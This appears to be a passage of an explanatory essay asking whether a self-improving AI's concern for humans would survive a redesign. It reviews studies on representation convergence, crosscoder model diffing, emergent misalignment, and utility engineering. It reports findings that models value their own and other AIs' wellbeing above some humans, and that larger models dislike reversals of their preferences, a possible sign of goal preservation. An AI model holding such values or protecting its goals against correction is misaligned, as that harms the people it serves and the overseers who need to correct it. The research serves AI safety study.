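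Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these papers disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness. Ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. They also show that the correction for chance can itself remove a trend, so they consider it unresolved whether networks converge in their overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

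Comparing pictures with text is probably a harsher test than a self-improving AI would face, since its old and new versions could learn from much the same data. When Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same kind, the models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Six language models from different families read captions of photographs and ordered the items within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So language models seem to agree even on fine distinctions, at least among familiar things. This is probably the most encouraging result for the hope that the concept of a human would survive a redesign.

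The convergence among present models may not carry over to an AI that redesigns itself. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that must do many tasks well, and they acknowledge that a special-purpose system might find efficient shortcuts detached from reality. An AI that rebuilt its world model to free computing power for calculating digits of pi might be such a system. They also suspect that present models are alike partly because researchers favour designs that imitate human reasoning, and an AI redesigning itself might not share that preference. A planning agent also needs a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored.

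Even if two networks' representations matched exactly, including all their neighbours, comparing them wouldn't tell us what they refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose some pattern in a network becomes active for living people and also for good imitations of them. The pattern could mean "person", so that activating for an imitation is a mistake, or it could correctly represent "person or good imitation".

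### What does further training do to a concept?

Similar concepts in separate models suggest that a concept would reappear after a redesign, but they don't show that a concern attached to the old version would move to the new one. *Model diffing* is a closer comparison because it compares a single model before and after *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

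One tool for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is the *crosscoder*. It takes the internal activity of both versions on the same text and learns a shared dictionary of features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond roughly to one concept. Each feature has one direction in the old model's activity and one in the new model's. If a feature is strong in both, the model has kept the concept. If it is strong only in the new model, fine-tuning seems to have added it.

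*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how a crosscoder can wrongly report a feature as new when the old model already had the concept but encoded it as a combination of other features. For example, the old model might have represented "the user is a child" with one feature for users and another for children, while the new model uses a single feature for the combination. The crosscoder would then report a new concept, although only the encoding had changed.

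The tools are improving. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports tests of a crosscoder variant on ten models fine-tuned in narrow, known ways. The variant found features behind the changed behaviour in all ten models, while an older method found them in six. The researchers checked the features by *steering*, strengthening or weakening a feature to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Some of the ten models show *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. Crosscoders can therefore find changes connected with harm, but a model that has become more willing to do harm may still have the same concept of harm.

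Fine-tuning is also a mild change compared with an ontological shift, because it adjusts an existing network. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models built by different companies, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, by matching 100 million pairs of internal states on the same text. Researchers could in principle use this method to compare an AI with its redesigned successor, and they might learn whether the old feature for "human" had a counterpart. To learn whether the successor's choices depended on that counterpart, they would have to steer the counterpart and watch what the successor did.

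### How do models rank humans against other things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models value by asking which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

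They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistent answers, and fitted these numbers so that

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ converts a difference into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as *x* pulls ahead. The larger the model, the better the fit. The largest models went round in circles, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in fewer than 1% of the triples tested.

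To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each group:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate between two groups is how many people in one have the same utility as a given number in the other. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AIs more than that of some humans.

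These ratios sound more extreme than the choices behind them. If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*. For example, if the groups differ by 0.69 in *b*, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3, the exchange rate is about 10 when *a* is 0.3 but only about 2 when *a* is 0.9. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred will appear to have enormous biases between groups, even if it only slightly prefers one to the other.

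### Do the answers hold when the wording changes?

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities stayed very similar in both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. But because the outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, two rankings of them can correlate strongly even if they order the nationalities quite differently.

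A critic found a change of wording that did matter. The original question presents the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model prefers. A model could take this as asking which news it would rather receive, and news that people in some country have been saved from a terminal illness also gives information about that country. When the critic reworded the question, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. One of the original researchers replied that the team had already added the words "who would otherwise die" to rule out assumptions about healthcare. He also said the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when the models could reason before answering. However, a later replication used a similar method on newer models and found only one that treated races and sexes about equally.

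The effect of reasoning seems especially relevant to a self-improving AI, which would have far more time to think than a model that must answer with one letter. If a little reasoning changes the exchange rates this much, the quick answers are poor evidence of what the AI would value after much more reasoning.

A model may not even have a single ranking. Suppose it chooses a person over a dog 80% of the time, and a dog over a robot 70% of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus the same amount of random noise for every option, it should choose the person over the robot at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models break this rule even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed. One of its tests used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. The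 result is evidence against a single ranking with equal noise, but weaker evidence against the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own amount of noise and can also break the rule. If a model does switch between several rankings, its concern for humans is several concerns, and a redesign might keep some and lose others.

### Do models act on what they say they prefer?

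Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven recent models the same kind of forced choice, about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted about 94% of those held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

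If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better entries for the ones they preferred. Judges chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since an instruction to try hard produced the better entry 77% of the time. The prize also affected their writing. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred their entries to ones written with no prize on offer only 40.5% of the time.

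The result shows that a model can give a coherent set of answers that has little influence on its behaviour, at least in this setting. The rankings could still reflect real preferences. Many of the comparisons were between saving one group and saving another, and a model might reasonably do its best for either. Developers also train models to give every user good work, which could hide a real preference.

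A forced choice also doesn't show whether an AI's concern for humans is weak or strong. An AI that gave humans a weight of a trillionth and had no interest in kayaks would always choose saving a child over receiving a kayak, and so would an AI devoted to children. To tell them apart, the questions would have to set human lives against large amounts of whatever the AI mainly wants, and its answers would have to determine how much of that it actually got.

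The one finding of Mazeika and colleagues about changes in values is mildly discouraging. They asked models about futures in which one of the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike a reversal more when the preference was stronger. The researchers stress that this doesn't show models resisting such changes. But if a self-improving AI had the same tendency, it would protect its main goals and do little to protect a weak concern for humans.

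### An experiment that would come closer

A better test would let an agent replace its own world model and then measure what it gives up for the things it valued before. Researchers could build a simulated world that contains ore and villagers. The agent's utility would depend mainly on ore, with 5% depending on the villagers. During training, bodies and messages would always occur together in villagers, so the agent would never need to learn which of the two makes something a villager.

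The researchers then give the agent an untrained network with a different design that predicts the world better and uses less computing power. The agent trains this network on its recorded experience and must carry its values over before the researchers delete the old one. Its computing time is fixed, so working out what "villager" means in the new network leaves less time for finding ore.

Finally, the researchers introduce bodies that never send messages, messages from senders without bodies, and stored recordings from which a villager could be restarted. They measure how much ore the agent will give up to protect each, and compare it with what the agent would have given up for a villager before the change. If it used to give up five units for a villager and still does, the concern has survived. If it now gives up nothing, it has lost the concern. If it gives up five units for a recording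 and lets the villagers starve, the concern has shifted to a substitute.

The result would mean little without comparisons. A second group of agents should give the villagers half the weight in their utility function. If these agents translate the value well and the 5% agents don't, the low weight explains the difference, rather than a lack of skill. A third group should keep the old network and train for longer, to separate the effect of new concepts from ordinary forgetting. Varying whether agents need to predict villagers to find ore would also help, since a concept useful for the main goal should be more likely to survive.

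A similar test might work with language models. Researchers could train a model to have a mild preference for protecting an invented kind of creature, then let it prepare the training data for a successor with a different design, and repeat this for several generations. They would give each successor choices in which protecting the creatures meant doing less well on another goal. If a successor stopped protecting them, the researchers would use a crosscoder to see whether it had lost the concept of the creatures or only the concern for them.

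Neither experiment could test a weight anywhere near a trillionth. If an agent's estimate of how much ore a plan will produce is typically wrong by 2%, that error outweighs a term worth a thousandth of its utility even before the world model changes. Researchers could run the test at weights of 30%, 10% and 3% to see whether the concern survives less often as the weight falls, but they would have to extrapolate across more than ten orders of magnitude. The agents would also be far less capable than the AI in question, which might foresee the change in its concepts and prepare for it.
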